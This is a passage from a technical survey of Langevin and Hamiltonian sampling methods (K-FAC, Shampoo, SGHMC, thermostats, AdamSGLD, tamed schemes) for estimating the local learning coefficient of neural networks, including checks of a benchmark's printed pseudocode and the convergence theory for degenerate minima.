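**Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC)** treats each layer separately and approximates its block of F by the product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. This assumes that the inputs and gradients are independent. *Under the Influence* (2026), a comparison of methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples, describes a refinement called EK-FAC, which keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and re-estimates the curvature along each one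 with one more pass over the data. Adding γ to each curvature then gives the damped matrix exactly, and the square root used in the noise term is just as easy to compute.

Palacci and Hess (2018) tested Langevin sampling with a K-FAC preconditioner in *Scalable Natural Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Practice*. Their results concern only predictions. With a reasonable tuning budget, Langevin methods did not reduce overfitting or help against adversarial attacks, but they were significantly better at detecting inputs unlike the training data.

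Quasi-Newton methods estimate curvature from how the gradient changed over the last few steps. Barthelmé, Beffy and colleagues (2010), in *Discussions on "Riemann manifold Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo methods"*, doubted that the geometric theory explained why a metric should improve sampling, and suggested quasi-Newton methods as an alternative that needs only gradients. Their preliminary experiments indicated that these methods may reduce the correlation between samples. *Stochastic Quasi-Newton Langevin Monte Carlo* (2016) applies quasi-Newton methods to minibatch sampling.

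Minibatch noise is a serious obstacle to estimating curvature from gradient differences. At ε = 4 × 10⁻⁸ and a curvature of 1, one plain SGLD step changes the true gradient by about 0.0002, while the difference between two independent minibatch gradients has a random error of about 0.06. Computing both gradients on the same minibatch removes most of this error but requires a second gradient evaluation per step.

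*Scalable Stochastic Gradient Riemannian Langevin Dynamics in Non-Diagonal Metrics* (Yu, Williams and Klami, 2023) tests two metrics that work for any network structure, called Monge and Shampoo. The Monge metric is I + α²ggᵀ, where g is a running average of the gradient and α is a tuning parameter. Its inverse has a simple formula, so the sampler never has to store the matrix. But the metric shortens steps along only one direction at a time. Near a settled minimum, g consists mostly of minibatch noise, so the metric is unlikely to even out the curvature across thousands of steep directions.

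The Shampoo metric comes from the optimiser of the same name, which keeps two running averages of squared gradients for each weight matrix, one across rows and one across columns, and multiplies their inverse fourth roots. Unlike RMSProp, this can undo a rotation of a layer's inputs or outputs, but it evens out the curvatures less. If the gradient's second moments factorise in the way that K-FAC assumes, Shampoo reduces a spread of 10⁴ in the curvatures only to 10³, whereas RMSProp reduces it to 10² when directions line up with the weights.

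Yu and colleagues measured the average log-probability of the correct test label, for which values closer to zero are better. On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units and a prior that favours sparse weights scored −0.056 with Shampoo, −0.063 with RMSPropSGLD, −0.069 with Monge and −0.081 with plain SGLD. An epoch took 89 seconds with Shampoo and between 56 and 60 with the others. On CIFAR-10, a residual network with independent Gaussian priors scored −0.461 with Shampoo and −0.463 with plain SGLD, a gap smaller than the standard deviation across runs. RMSPropSGLD did worse, at −0.475.

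The Monge sampler was the best of four samplers on a funnel-shaped test distribution and slightly better than Shampoo on the smallest MNIST network with the sparse prior. In several other cases, including every CIFAR-10 run, the best α was zero, which turns the sampler into plain SGLD.

Yu and colleagues also recorded the average curvature of the regions each sampler visited. On the smallest MNIST network with the sparse prior, it was 25.8 for RMSPropSGLD, 17.8 for Shampoo and 14.7 for plain SGLD. They interpret the high RMSPropSGLD value as a sign of poor sampling, which is a useful warning for LLC work because curvature affects the estimate. They leave Γ out of both of their own samplers and justify this with Li and colleagues' bound, so the weaknesses of that bound apply to their samplers too.

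### Use on the LLC

No published LLC estimate appears to come from a Fisher, K-FAC, quasi-Newton or other Riemannian sampler with a full or block matrix. Recent applications still use diagonal preconditioning. For example, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) used RMSPropSGLD.

Hitchcock and Hoogland's deep linear networks would be a good place to test a curvature-matrix sampler. Their random rotations should give a K-FAC matrix a clear advantage over RMSProp at the less degenerate points. At the most degenerate points, where families of optimal weights cross, the experiment could compare a frozen matrix with one recomputed every few steps, with and without Γ. Based on the u²v² example, the sampler with the frozen matrix should mix slowly or diverge there, and the one with the recomputed matrix should give estimates that are too low unless it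 includes Γ.

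## Samplers with momentum: SGHMC, thermostats and an Adam-like method

A sampler with momentum carries part of each step over into the next, so the chain keeps moving in the same direction for a while. With full-data gradients, this lets the chain explore gently sloped directions much faster. With minibatches, momentum also accumulates gradient noise, and most of the speedup disappears unless the sampler offsets that noise.

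### One step of SGHMC

*Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Chen, Fox and Guestrin, 2014) introduced SGHMC, which gives each weight a momentum p, the distance the weight will move next. One step goes as follows.

1. Draw a minibatch and compute the average loss gradient g.
2. Update the momentum: p ← (1 − α) · p − r · (γ(w − w₀) + β̃g) + √(2αr) · η.
3. Move the weights: w ← w + p.

The friction α, between 0 and 1, sets how much momentum the chain loses at each step, and the learning rate r scales the gradient. Without the noise term, this is gradient descent with momentum, and Chen and colleagues suggest borrowing its usual settings, such as α = 0.1 or 0.01. As *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) notes, a friction of 1 turns SGHMC into SGLD. In the notation used here, the matching SGLD step size is ε = 2r. *Hamiltonian ABC* (2015) describes SGLD as drawing a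 fresh momentum at every update, which limits the benefit of the dynamics but also stops errors from building up.

Where the loss is flat, a chain with friction α keeps its direction for about 1/α steps. After K steps it has spread by about √(2rK/α), compared with √(2rK) for SGLD. In a sloped direction with total pull k, the relaxation time is about α/(rk) steps when α² is well above 4rk. Lowering the friction speeds up the chain until α² is about 4rk. Below that, the chain oscillates across the minimum and the effect of its starting point takes about 2/α steps to fade, so lowering the friction further slows it down.

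We again use the benchmark's β̃ and γ with full-data gradients, and allow a discretisation error of 10 per cent in a direction of curvature 1. SGLD then needs about 48,000 steps to relax in a direction of curvature 0.0001, while SGHMC with α = 0.013 needs about 160.

### Minibatch noise heats the chain

Under the target distribution, the square of each component of p averages r. This average acts as a temperature. If it is too high, the chain also spreads too widely around the minimum, and the LLC estimate is too high.

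Chen and colleagues first tried momentum without friction by putting a minibatch gradient into Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which was designed for exact gradients. They proved that the gradient noise continually increases the entropy of the chain's distribution, so the chain drifts away from its target. They simulated this on the loss θ²/2, with gradient noise of variance 4 and a step of 0.1 for 15,000 steps, and the trajectory diverged. The noise adds 0.02 to the average energy at each step, or 300 over the whole run, while the correct average is 1.

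Friction removes this energy, and in SGHMC it removes about 2α times the average of p² at each step. The injected noise adds 2αr, and minibatch noise adds r²c, where c is again the variance of the gradient error after multiplication by β̃. Gains and losses balance when the average of p² is r · (1 + rc/(2α)), so the temperature is too high by the factor in brackets.

Solving the update exactly for one direction, as for plain SGLD, shows what this direction adds to λ̂:

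(1/2) · (β̃a/k) · (1 + rc/(2α)) / (1 − rk/(4 − 2α)).

Setting α = 1 and r = ε/2 recovers the SGLD formula. Lower friction makes the minibatch error larger, because the chain accumulates gradient errors over about 1/α steps. The table compares SGLD with SGHMC at the benchmark's settings. The correct contribution is 0.50.

| Sampler | Learning rate r | Added to λ̂ by a direction with a = 1 | Relaxation time for a = 0.0001 (steps) |
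|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD (α = 1) | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.55 | 6.1 million |
| SGHMC (α = 0.1) | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.02 | 610,000 |
| SGHMC (α = 0.1) | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.55 | 6.1 million |

At the same learning rate, SGHMC relaxes ten times faster in the shallow direction but has ten times the noise error in the steep one. When the learning rates are chosen to give both samplers the same noise error, they relax at the same speed. Both the noise error and the relaxation time depend on the ratio r/α, so for a given noise error, changing the friction can't speed up the chain by more than a factor of about two. Momentum alone therefore solves the discretisation problem but not the minibatch problem.

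Chen and colleagues' own remedy is to inject less noise. If ĉ is an estimate of c, the sampler reduces the variance of the injected noise from 2αr to 2αr − r²ĉ, and minibatch noise supplies the rest. An exact estimate removes the noise error. But the injected variance cannot be negative, so r can be at most 2α/ĉ in the noisiest direction. With one friction for all weights, the direction with a = 0.0001 then still needs at least 640,000 steps, about 13 times the length of the benchmark's runs. Chen and colleagues also allow the simplest choice, ĉ = 0, because the error vanishes as the learning rate goes to zero. The benchmark's SGHMC uses ĉ = 0.

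The experiments in the 2014 paper used much milder noise than the benchmark. On a two-dimensional Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, Chen and colleagues drew ten million samples at each of five step sizes. SGHMC estimated the covariance more accurately than SGLD, and its successive samples were far less correlated. But the ratio of gradient-noise variance to curvature in the steep direction was 0.1, compared with about 145 in the benchmark if the model's noise follows the identity used earlier. On MNIST, with a network of 100 hidden units, SGHMC reached a low test error much sooner than SGLD. On a million film ratings, their prediction errors were nearly equal, at 0.8411 and 0.8412.

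### A thermostat for noise of unknown size

Estimating c is difficult in a large network. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Sampling Using Stochastic Gradient Thermostats*, avoided it by letting the friction adjust itself. Their sampler, the stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT), takes its name from a device that physicists use to hold simulated molecules at a fixed temperature. It replaces the constant friction with a variable ξ. In the units used above, one step is

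p ← (1 − ξ) · p − r · (γ(w − w₀) + β̃g) + √(2Ar) · η,

w ← w + p,

ξ ← ξ + ‖p‖²/d − r.

The constant A sets the size of the injected noise, and d is the number of weights. The last line compares the average of p² over the weights with its expected value r. Because kinetic energy is proportional to ‖p‖², the friction rises when the kinetic energy is above its expected value and falls when it is below.

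Suppose that every direction has curvature 1, that A and the starting friction are both 0.1, and that r = 2 × 10⁻⁸. The injected noise alone would keep the average of p² at r, but minibatch noise adds slightly more energy than the injected noise does. The average therefore climbs to about 2.05r within a few dozen steps. While the average is above r, ξ increases at every step, and the stronger friction brings the average down. When ξ reaches 0.205, friction removes energy as fast as the two noise sources add it, and the average returns to r. If ξ overshoots, the average falls below r and ξ decreases again. ξ therefore settles at A + rc/2 without the sampler ever computing c.

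This cycle is very slow at the step sizes that LLC estimation requires. In the example, the gap adds about 2 × 10⁻⁸ to the friction per step, so after 50,000 steps the friction has risen by only 0.001 of the required 0.105. Over such a run, SGNHT behaves almost exactly like SGHMC with constant friction. Multiplying the gap by a gain makes the thermostat faster without changing the target distribution. A gain of 10⁵ would shorten the adjustment to roughly a hundred steps here.

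The simple update also has an error even with full-data gradients. At A = 0.1, the thermostat then settles at a friction of about 0.106, and the chain's variance is about 5 per cent too small. Leimkuhler and Shang (2015), in *Adaptive Thermostats for Noisy Gradient Systems*, proposed a better numerical scheme for the same thermostat. They report fourth-order convergence for averages that depend only on position, which include the average loss in an LLC estimate. Halving a small step would therefore cut the error in these averages by a factor of about 16.

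### When the noise is unequal

A single thermostat can only correct the average temperature. It gives every direction the right temperature only if the gradient noise has the same variance in all directions and that variance stays constant as the chain moves. Trained networks satisfy neither condition. Under the identity used earlier, the noise variance in a direction is proportional to the curvature, so if a network's curvatures differ by a factor of 10,000, its noise variances do too. The noise also depends on position. For the loss u²v²/2, the noise variance along u is proportional to v².

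The unequal noise makes steep directions too hot and shallow ones too cold. At a non-degenerate minimum these errors cancel in the LLC estimate, because each direction adds half its relative temperature and the thermostat keeps the average relative temperature at 1. They don't cancel at a degenerate minimum, where exactly flat directions receive no minibatch noise and are therefore cold. To keep the average at 1, the curved directions must be too hot on average. Only the curved directions add to the estimate, so it is too high.

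If one direction in ten has curvature 1 and the rest are flat, the settings in the example above give the curved directions a temperature of 1.85. With constant friction their temperature would be 2.05, so even a fully adjusted thermostat removes less than a fifth of the error. If nearly all the noise came from minibatches, the estimate would approach d/2 however many directions were flat, and so would carry no information about degeneracy.

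One way to relax the assumption is to use more thermostats. In *High-Order Stochastic Gradient Thermostats for Bayesian Learning of Deep Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues give each weight its own momentum and friction. The friction update for weight i becomes ξᵢ ← ξᵢ + pᵢ² − r. *Thermostat-assisted continuously-tempered Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian learning* (2017) also uses independent thermostats, which it describes as negative feedback controllers on the momenta.

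With one thermostat per weight, each weight reaches the right average temperature whatever its noise level. But the square of a single momentum fluctuates far more than the average square over a million weights, so the gain has to be much smaller and the thermostats take longer to adjust. Like RMSProp, the method also has trouble when steep and flat directions are each spread across many weights. The thermostats then settle at nearly the same friction, and the steep directions stay too hot.

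*Covariance-Controlled Adaptive Langevin Thermostat for Large-Scale Bayesian Sampling* (2015) adds a second friction term to the thermostat, proportional to the estimated covariance matrix of the gradient noise. This term cancels the part of the heating that varies with direction and position, so the thermostat only has to correct the remaining error. In a large network the covariance matrix must be approximated, and a diagonal approximation has the same weakness as using a separate thermostat for each weight.

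### Checking the benchmark's printed updates

The pseudocode for both samplers in Hitchcock and Hoogland's appendix differs from the originals in ways that would affect an LLC estimate. The first difference, which applies to both samplers, is that the pseudocode multiplies the gradient by ε/2 but injects noise of variance 2αε and draws the starting momentum with variance ε. In Chen and colleagues' rule, the gradient factor also appears in the noise variance, so a factor of ε/2 requires a variance of αε.

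With twice that variance, the chain has twice the right temperature and samples the square root of the target density, which halves both β̃ and γ. The excess loss then doubles, so a long run with small steps would give an estimate of about 2λ. Either changing ε/2 to ε or halving the variance of both the injected noise and the starting momentum would correct this.

The second difference is the order of the updates. Chen and colleagues move the weights and then compute the gradient at the new position. The printed version computes the gradient first, then moves the weights with the old momentum. On a quadratic loss, this order lowers the stability limit on εk from 8 − 4α to 2α. At α = 0.1, the limit falls from 7.6 to 0.2, while plain SGLD is stable up to 4.

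The third concerns only SGNHT. The friction update in the pseudocode is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + ‖pₜ‖/d − ε,

with the norm of the momentum where the squared norm should be. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Gradient MCMC Algorithms with High-Order Integrators* (2016), which shares two authors with the original thermostat paper, gives the rule with the squared norm. The difference matters because momenta are tiny. If each component of p has variance ε, then ‖p‖²/d is about ε, as it should be, but ‖p‖/d is about √(ε/d). The two agree only when ε = 1/d.

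The printed rule therefore makes the friction depend on network size. At ε = 10⁻⁶, over 50,000 steps, the friction would fall by about 0.03 for a network of 10 million weights and rise by about 0.45 for a network of 10,000 weights. Neither change measures excess energy as intended.

Restoring the square alone would not fix the printed sampler, because it also scales the injected noise by the current friction αₜ, whereas the original keeps that noise constant. When the injected noise grows with the friction, more friction reduces the effect of the minibatch noise but never cancels it. The average of p² therefore stays above ε at every level of friction, so the friction keeps rising.

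Two libraries keep the injected noise separate from the thermostat. SGNHT in Timaeus' *devinterp.optim*, a package for LLC estimation, takes a fixed diffusion factor, 0.01 by default. Normal Computing's version takes a friction coefficient, also 0.01 by default, and starts the thermostat at that value.

These may be errors only in the printed pseudocode. Hitchcock and Hoogland report that SGHMC and SGNHT were both accurate on small networks at their best step sizes. A sampler at twice the right temperature could achieve this only if an opposite error, such as incomplete mixing, cancelled the excess. Running the actual code on a one-dimensional quadratic loss, where the contribution should be 0.5, would settle this in seconds. If the code matches the pseudocode, the slowly changing friction would help explain why the two samplers gave such similar results.

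### Preconditioning and momentum together

In *Bayesian Optimization with Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (2016), Springenberg, Klein and colleagues introduced scale-adapted SGHMC, which combines RMSProp's rule with Chen and colleagues' noise estimate. During burn-in, the sampler keeps a running average V̂ᵢ of each weight's squared gradient and uses 1/√V̂ᵢ as that weight's step-size factor Gᵢ. It freezes these averages before collecting samples, so it needs no correction term Γ.

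The second use of V̂ᵢ is as an estimate of the gradient noise. Near a minimum almost all of the average squared gradient is minibatch noise, so V̂ᵢ is close to cᵢ. *Fully Bayesian Autoencoders with Latent Sparse Gaussian Processes* (2023) gives this kind of diagonal estimate for SGHMC. The injected noise for weight i then has variance

2αrGᵢ − r²Gᵢ²V̂ᵢ = 2αrGᵢ − r²,

so the same number r² comes off for every weight.

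In the earlier example of two weights with curvatures of 1 and 0.0001, each aligned with its own direction, the injected noise for the steep weight falls to zero at r ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵ when α = 0.1. At half that value of r, the shallow weight relaxes in about 13,000 steps, and minibatch noise causes no error if its estimate is exact. RMSPropSGLD needed about 62,000 steps and still had an error of 10 per cent in the steep direction. Half of the steep weight's noise comes from minibatches at this r, so an estimate of minibatch noise that is 10 per cent too low makes the steep direction's contribution about 5 per cent too high.

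Most of this improvement comes from subtracting the noise rather than from momentum, and it depends on steep directions lining up with individual weights. When they do not, V̂ᵢ overstates the noise in flat directions and understates it in steep ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland call scale-adapted SGHMC a natural candidate for their benchmark but have not tested it.

### AdamSGLD

Adam is a popular training method that divides a running average of the gradient by the root of a running average of its square. The benchmark's AdamSGLD is RMSPropSGLD with one change: the running average m replaces the current gradient. At each step it updates

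mᵢ ← b₁mᵢ + (1 − b₁)gᵢ,

then uses m̂ᵢ = mᵢ/(1 − b₁ᵗ) where RMSPropSGLD uses gᵢ. The running average of squared gradients has its own decay rate, b₂, and the sampler divides it by 1 − b₂ᵗ to get v̂ᵢ. The localisation term uses the current position, without averaging.

The localisation term uses the current position, without averaging.

The divisions by 1 − b₁ᵗ and 1 − b₂ᵗ come from Adam, where both averages start at zero and would otherwise be too small at first. Here v starts at 1, so the division makes v̂ too large, about 99 after the first update when b₂ = 0.99. This only shortens the early steps. The printed loop starts at t = 0, where both divisors are zero, so a working version has to start at t = 1.

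Hitchcock and Hoogland credit the method to Kim, Song and Liang (2020), in *Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Algorithms with Adaptive Drifts*, but that paper's sampler is different. It keeps the current gradient and adds a second drift to it:

Δw = −ε · (∇U + a · m/√(V + s)) + √(2ε) · η.

Here ∇U is the minibatch gradient of the full negative log density, m and V are running averages of past values of ∇U and its square, and a is a constant. The sampler preconditions neither the gradient nor the noise. In an LLC run with the benchmark's β̃, it would be close to plain SGLD, because a weight with curvature 1 has gradient noise of about 3,000, while m/√V cannot exceed about 7 at the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999. The constant a, which is 0.1 in Kim and colleagues' Gaussian test, would have to be in the thousands to matter.

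A simpler version in the same paper adds a · m without dividing by √V. For small steps, m is close to the true gradient on average, so the total drift is 1 + a times the strength that matches the noise. The chain then samples the target density raised to the power 1 + a, and the LLC estimate is λ/(1 + a), or half the true value at the paper's typical a = 1.

Kim and colleagues prove that averages from both versions converge to their posterior values, which contradicts the calculation above. The proof's weak point is a lemma that bounds the error from extra drift by the drift's average square divided by the length of the run. The bound comes from the 2016 convergence paper, where the gradient errors have mean zero and cancel over time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their drift does not have mean zero and say the proof still works. But a drift that always points towards the minimum does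 not cancel, however long the chain runs.

Their Gaussian test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it used a = 0.01 for the simple version, which would change the variances by about 1 per cent. The simple version did well at optimisation. On a regression whose loss surface has long, narrow ravines, it found the true parameters in all five runs, and the Adam version did so in four. SGLD, SGHMC and RMSPropSGLD failed in all five. On CIFAR-10, the simple version had the best test accuracy, 93.51 per cent, just ahead of SGHMC at 93.47. The image experiments ran at a temperature of 10⁻⁵, so they test optimisation much more than sampling.

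### What gradient averaging does to the target

The benchmark's AdamSGLD averages the drift but adds fresh noise directly to the weights. In SGHMC, by contrast, both the gradient and the injected noise pass through the momentum, which keeps them in balance. With a constant preconditioner and a negligible Gaussian pull, solving the update for one direction of AdamSGLD gives, for small steps,

variance ≈ (1/k) · (1 + (εk/4) · (1 + b₁)/(1 − b₁) + εc/4),

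where ε now stands for the weight's effective step size.

The last term, the minibatch error, is the same as in SGLD. Averaging smooths the gradient, but each minibatch error still enters the weights in full, spread over several steps. The middle term is the discretisation error. The averaged gradient lags the chain by several steps, so the drift corrects displacements late and the chain spreads further. At b₁ = 0.9, a common value in training, this error is 19 times as large as in SGLD. At the benchmark's settings the minibatch error would still be about 8 times as large as the discretisation error, but with low label noise or large batches the delay could become the main source of bias. Both terms vanish as ε goes to zero, so the sampler has the right target in that limit.

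Averaging does not speed up shallow directions either, because the average drift has the same size as the drift it replaces. A direction still needs about 2/(εk) steps to relax. Averaging does make the weights move less after a sudden large gradient, because at b₁ = 0.9 and b₂ = 0.99 the ratio of |m| to √v cannot exceed about 2.3, compared with 10 for RMSPropSGLD.

The stability limit also rises, from εk = 4 to εk = 76 at b₁ = 0.9. At εk = 4, where plain SGLD diverges, the averaged sampler remains stable, but its variance is 21 times too large. This may partly explain why Hitchcock and Hoogland saw AdamSGLD lose accuracy gradually as the step size grew, with no obvious sign of a problem in the loss traces.

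## What convergence theory covers when minima are degenerate

Most convergence proofs for Langevin samplers assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. Deep networks exceed that limit, and simple samplers can provably diverge when this happens. LLC runs are short and stay close to w₀, so divergence far away matters less for them. The bigger gap in the theory is that these runs end long before the chain has covered its target distribution.

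### The standard assumptions

Let U again be the negative logarithm of the target density, which is β̃L plus the Gaussian pull. The most common assumption is a global Lipschitz condition on the gradient of U:

‖∇U(w₁) − ∇U(w₂)‖ ≤ α · ‖w₁ − w₂‖ for all w₁ and w₂.

The same constant α must work everywhere, so the curvature has an upper limit and the gradient grows at most in proportion to distance.

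The alternative, which Vollmer and colleagues use, is a Lyapunov function. This is a function V ≥ 1 that is large far from the minimum and tends to fall as the chain moves inward. It must have bounded second derivatives and satisfy, for some constant C,

‖∇V‖² + ‖∇U‖² ≤ C · V.

If U has bounded second derivatives, it grows at most quadratically and its gradient again grows at most linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland surveyed the global guarantees for SGLD and found that all of them rely on one of these conditions or on another limit on the gradient's growth.

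Neither condition depends on whether the minimum is degenerate. The loss √(1 + w⁴) − 1 has a degenerate minimum at zero, where it is close to w⁴/2 and its LLC is 1/4, but far away it grows like w² and its gradient is Lipschitz. The loss w² + w⁴ has a non-degenerate minimum and violates both conditions. In neural networks, degeneracy and fast growth usually occur together because both arise from multiplying weights across layers.

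### Overshooting on a quartic loss

On L = w⁴ with full-data gradients and a negligible pull, one step of SGLD, also known as an Euler step, gives

w_new = w · (1 − 2εβ̃w²) + √ε · η.

The multiplier in brackets depends on w here, whereas on a quadratic loss it is constant. Once |w| exceeds 1/√(εβ̃), the multiplier is below −1, so the chain lands on the other side of the minimum and farther out, where the gradient is steeper. A smaller ε moves this threshold outward but does not remove it. At ε = 10⁻⁵ and the benchmark's β̃ of 72,400, the threshold is about 1.2. Without noise, a chain at 1.44 moves to −2.88, then 31.7, then about −46,000, and two steps later the number is too large for single precision.

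A chain that starts at the minimum almost never reaches the threshold. Its standard deviation under the target is about 0.035, so the threshold is 33 standard deviations away.

Flat valleys are riskier because the loss has no gradient along them to limit how far the weights move. On L = u²v²/2, steps along v become unstable once |u| exceeds 2/√(εβ̃), which is 2.35 at ε = 10⁻⁵. After 50,000 steps along the valley, a weight's position has a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the threshold is nearly four standard deviations away. At ε = 3 × 10⁻⁵, the threshold is only one and a half standard deviations away. Past the threshold, v grows in magnitude at each step until it either pushes u back towards zero or both weights diverge.

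### What the divergence theorems prove

*Exponential convergence of Langevin distributions and their discrete approximations* (Roberts and Tweedie, 1996) shows that simple discretisations can fail to converge even when the continuous process does. Its examples include targets whose log density is a polynomial with degenerate critical points. It also shows that adding an accept-reject step does not guarantee exponentially fast convergence.

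*Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method* (Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden, 2009) describes a 2002 result by Mattingly, Stuart and Higham for a single variable with drift −x³. At any fixed step size, the average of x² under Euler's method goes to infinity as the number of steps grows. With positive probability, the chain's distance from zero stays above a bound that doubles at every step.

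Hutzenthaler and colleagues fixed the total time and divided it into N steps. They proved that, for every p ≥ 1, the average of |x|^p goes to infinity as N grows, even though it is finite for the exact process. Escapes become exponentially rare, but the escaping values grow double-exponentially, which is enough to make the average diverge.

Hitchcock and Hoogland summarise this theorem as showing that the sampler diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly, which is slightly too strong. The theorem covers only one dimension and excludes very mild growth such as x · log|x|. It also concerns averages over all possible runs, while individual runs over a fixed time converge to the exact process as the step size shrinks.

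Hutzenthaler and Jentzen (2009), in *Convergence of the stochastic Euler scheme for locally Lipschitz coefficients*, showed why simulations can still work. With N time steps and N² runs, the average over the runs converges to the right answer, because escapes are so rare that probably none of the runs contains one. For the drift −x³, they estimated the average of x² at time 1 with 512 steps and got 0.4537, against a reference value of 0.4529. After rescaling, an LLC run on w⁴ with the benchmark's β̃ and ε = 10⁻⁷ is the same equation, run to time 1.9 in 50,000 steps, which are about 50 times finer than theirs.

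This result does not extend to networks, because the proof assumes one dimension, exact gradients and a loss whose curvature cannot become arbitrarily negative. The loss (uv − 1)², which describes a two-layer linear network with one weight per layer, violates the last assumption. At u = v = R, its curvature in the direction where u rises and v falls at the same rate is 2 − 2R², which decreases without bound as R grows.

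Noise that grows with distance, as minibatch noise often does, can also cause errors without warning. Hutzenthaler and colleagues simulated an equation with such noise in ten batches of 100,000 runs. At the highest noise level, every batch failed numerically. At the next level down, five batches failed and the other five gave estimates between 0.51 and 0.55, against a correct value of 1.54. At a milder level, no batch failed, but all ten estimates were at least 20 per cent too low.

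### Why deep linear networks violate both assumptions

Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of an N-layer deep linear network on a regression task is, with probability one, a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights. Each entry of the product matrix W is a sum of products of one weight from each layer, so it has degree N, and squaring the error doubles this. Their proof shows that the degree-2N terms do not cancel when the inputs come from a distribution with a density. A shorter argument is that these terms add up to the average of ‖Wx‖² over the inputs x, which is positive for some weights unless every input is zero.

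The second derivatives of the loss therefore have degree 2N − 2. The Lipschitz condition requires them to be bounded, which is possible only if N = 1. The Lyapunov condition also fails when N > 1, because V grows at most quadratically while ‖∇U‖² has degree 4N − 2. The Gaussian pull adds only quadratic terms, so it cannot restore either condition. The benchmark's largest networks have up to 40 layers, so their losses can have degree 80.

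### Tamed schemes

*Taming* modifies the drift so that it cannot overshoot. Brosse, Durmus and colleagues (2017), in *The Tamed Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, analysed two versions, and the one that treats each weight separately is closest to RMSProp. If dᵢ = (ε/2) · ∂U/∂wᵢ is the usual drift, the tamed sampler moves weight i by

−dᵢ / (1 + |dᵢ|) + √ε · ηᵢ.

Small drifts hardly change, and no drift can move a weight by more than 1 in one step. On w⁴ at ε = 10⁻⁵, a noiseless chain at 1.44 now moves to 0.63, then 0.36, then 0.30.

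With exact gradients, the tamed chain converges to a unique stationary distribution whose distance from the target is at most a constant times √ε. The proof allows the gradient to grow like any polynomial, but requires that, far from the minimum, it become arbitrarily large and keep pointing outward to at least some fixed degree. The curvature at the minimum can be zero, so the result covers w⁴.

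The two-layer loss (uv − 1)² does not qualify, even with the Gaussian pull. At the point (R, 1) with R large, the gradient points almost entirely along v, across the valley, while the outward direction is nearly along u. The cosine of the angle between them is about 2/R, which tends to zero as R grows.

RMSPropSGLD also limits the drift, but it has no comparable convergence proof. Taming doesn't change the noise, and its effect on the drift vanishes as ε goes to zero, so the chain approaches the correct target distribution, whereas RMSPropSGLD without the correction term Γ can approach the wrong one. Freezing the running average v fixes this but removes the limit on the drift, because a sudden large gradient no longer raises v. Taming the drift in the rescaled coordinates would restore a limit. Brosse and colleagues' theorem would then apply under the same assumptions, because a constant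 preconditioner only rescales the coordinates.

Another remedy is to shrink the step wherever the gradient is large. *An Adaptive Euler-Maruyama Scheme for SDEs* does this because Euler steps can destroy the average inward pull that keeps the continuous process stable.

### Recent theory and the assumptions it needs

*Non-asymptotic convergence bounds for modified tamed unadjusted Langevin algorithm in non-convex setting* (2022) reports that most guarantees for plain and tamed samplers still needed a Lipschitz gradient or strong convexity. Later work often uses weaker assumptions. *kTULA* (2025), which gives improved error bounds for a tamed sampler, lists two of them, convexity at infinity (U is convex outside some bounded region) and dissipativity (w · ∇U grows at least in proportion to ‖w‖²). *Tamed Langevin sampling under weaker conditions* (2024) instead assumes a Poincaré inequality,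 which bounds the variance of any smooth function under the target by a constant times the average of its squared gradient. One of its two samplers needs no convexity assumption.

The table applies these conditions to three losses with degenerate minima, each with the Gaussian pull added.

| Condition | √(1 + w⁴) − 1 | w⁴ | (uv − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz gradient | yes | no | no |
| Convexity at infinity | yes | yes | no |
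| Gradient keeps pointing outward | yes | yes | no |
| Dissipativity | yes | yes | yes |
| Poincaré inequality | yes | yes | yes |

Dissipativity holds for deep linear networks of any depth. Scaling all the weights by a factor s multiplies the output ŷ by s^N, so for one example with label y,

w · ∇L = 2N · (‖ŷ‖² − ŷ · y) ≥ −N‖y‖²/2.

The loss can therefore push the chain outward only to a limited extent, and the Gaussian pull outweighs this far from the minimum.

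The Poincaré inequality holds for (uv − 1)², but its constant is too poor to give a useful convergence bound. The minima form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. To cross between them, a chain has to pass a point where L is at least 1, which multiplies the density by about e^(−72,400) at the benchmark's β̃. If w₀ = (1, 1) and γ = 1, the negative curve holds roughly 1 per cent of the target's probability. A convergence guarantee for the whole target therefore has to include the time to cross, even though a local run should never do so.

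*The Tamed Subgradient Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm beyond Convexity* (2026) describes further results that allow fast-growing gradients under an inequality of this kind, but these results are for exact gradients. Other researchers have adapted taming to minibatches. The 2025 proof for Rajpal and colleagues' adaptive sampler assumes that gradients grow at most linearly, so it allows degenerate minima like that of √(1 + w⁴) − 1 but excludes w⁴.

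### What short runs measure

Even when a theorem's assumptions hold, it guarantees very little for runs of this length. The 2018 SGLD analysis by Brosse and colleagues covers √(1 + w⁴) − 1, because the Gaussian pull makes U strongly convex. It guarantees that each step multiplies the squared distance between the chain's distribution and its stationary distribution by at most 1 − εγ/2. At ε = 10⁻⁷ and γ = 1, the guaranteed reduction over 50,000 steps is only 0.25 per cent. When the network has flat directions, no theorem could guarantee convergence to the full target in such a run, because the chain has barely begun to spread along them.

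A short calculation suggests why the estimates can still be good. Let x be the displacement from w₀ and D the number of weights. With exact gradients and small steps, ‖x‖² changes in one step by ε · (D − x · ∇U) on average. Suppose that the excess loss is multiplied by s^p when x is multiplied by s, so that p = 2 for a quadratic loss and p = 4 for w⁴. Then x · ∇L is p times the excess loss, and averaging over the recorded steps gives

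λ̂ = (D − S − γ · average of ‖x‖²) / p,

where S is the average growth of ‖x‖² per step, divided by ε.

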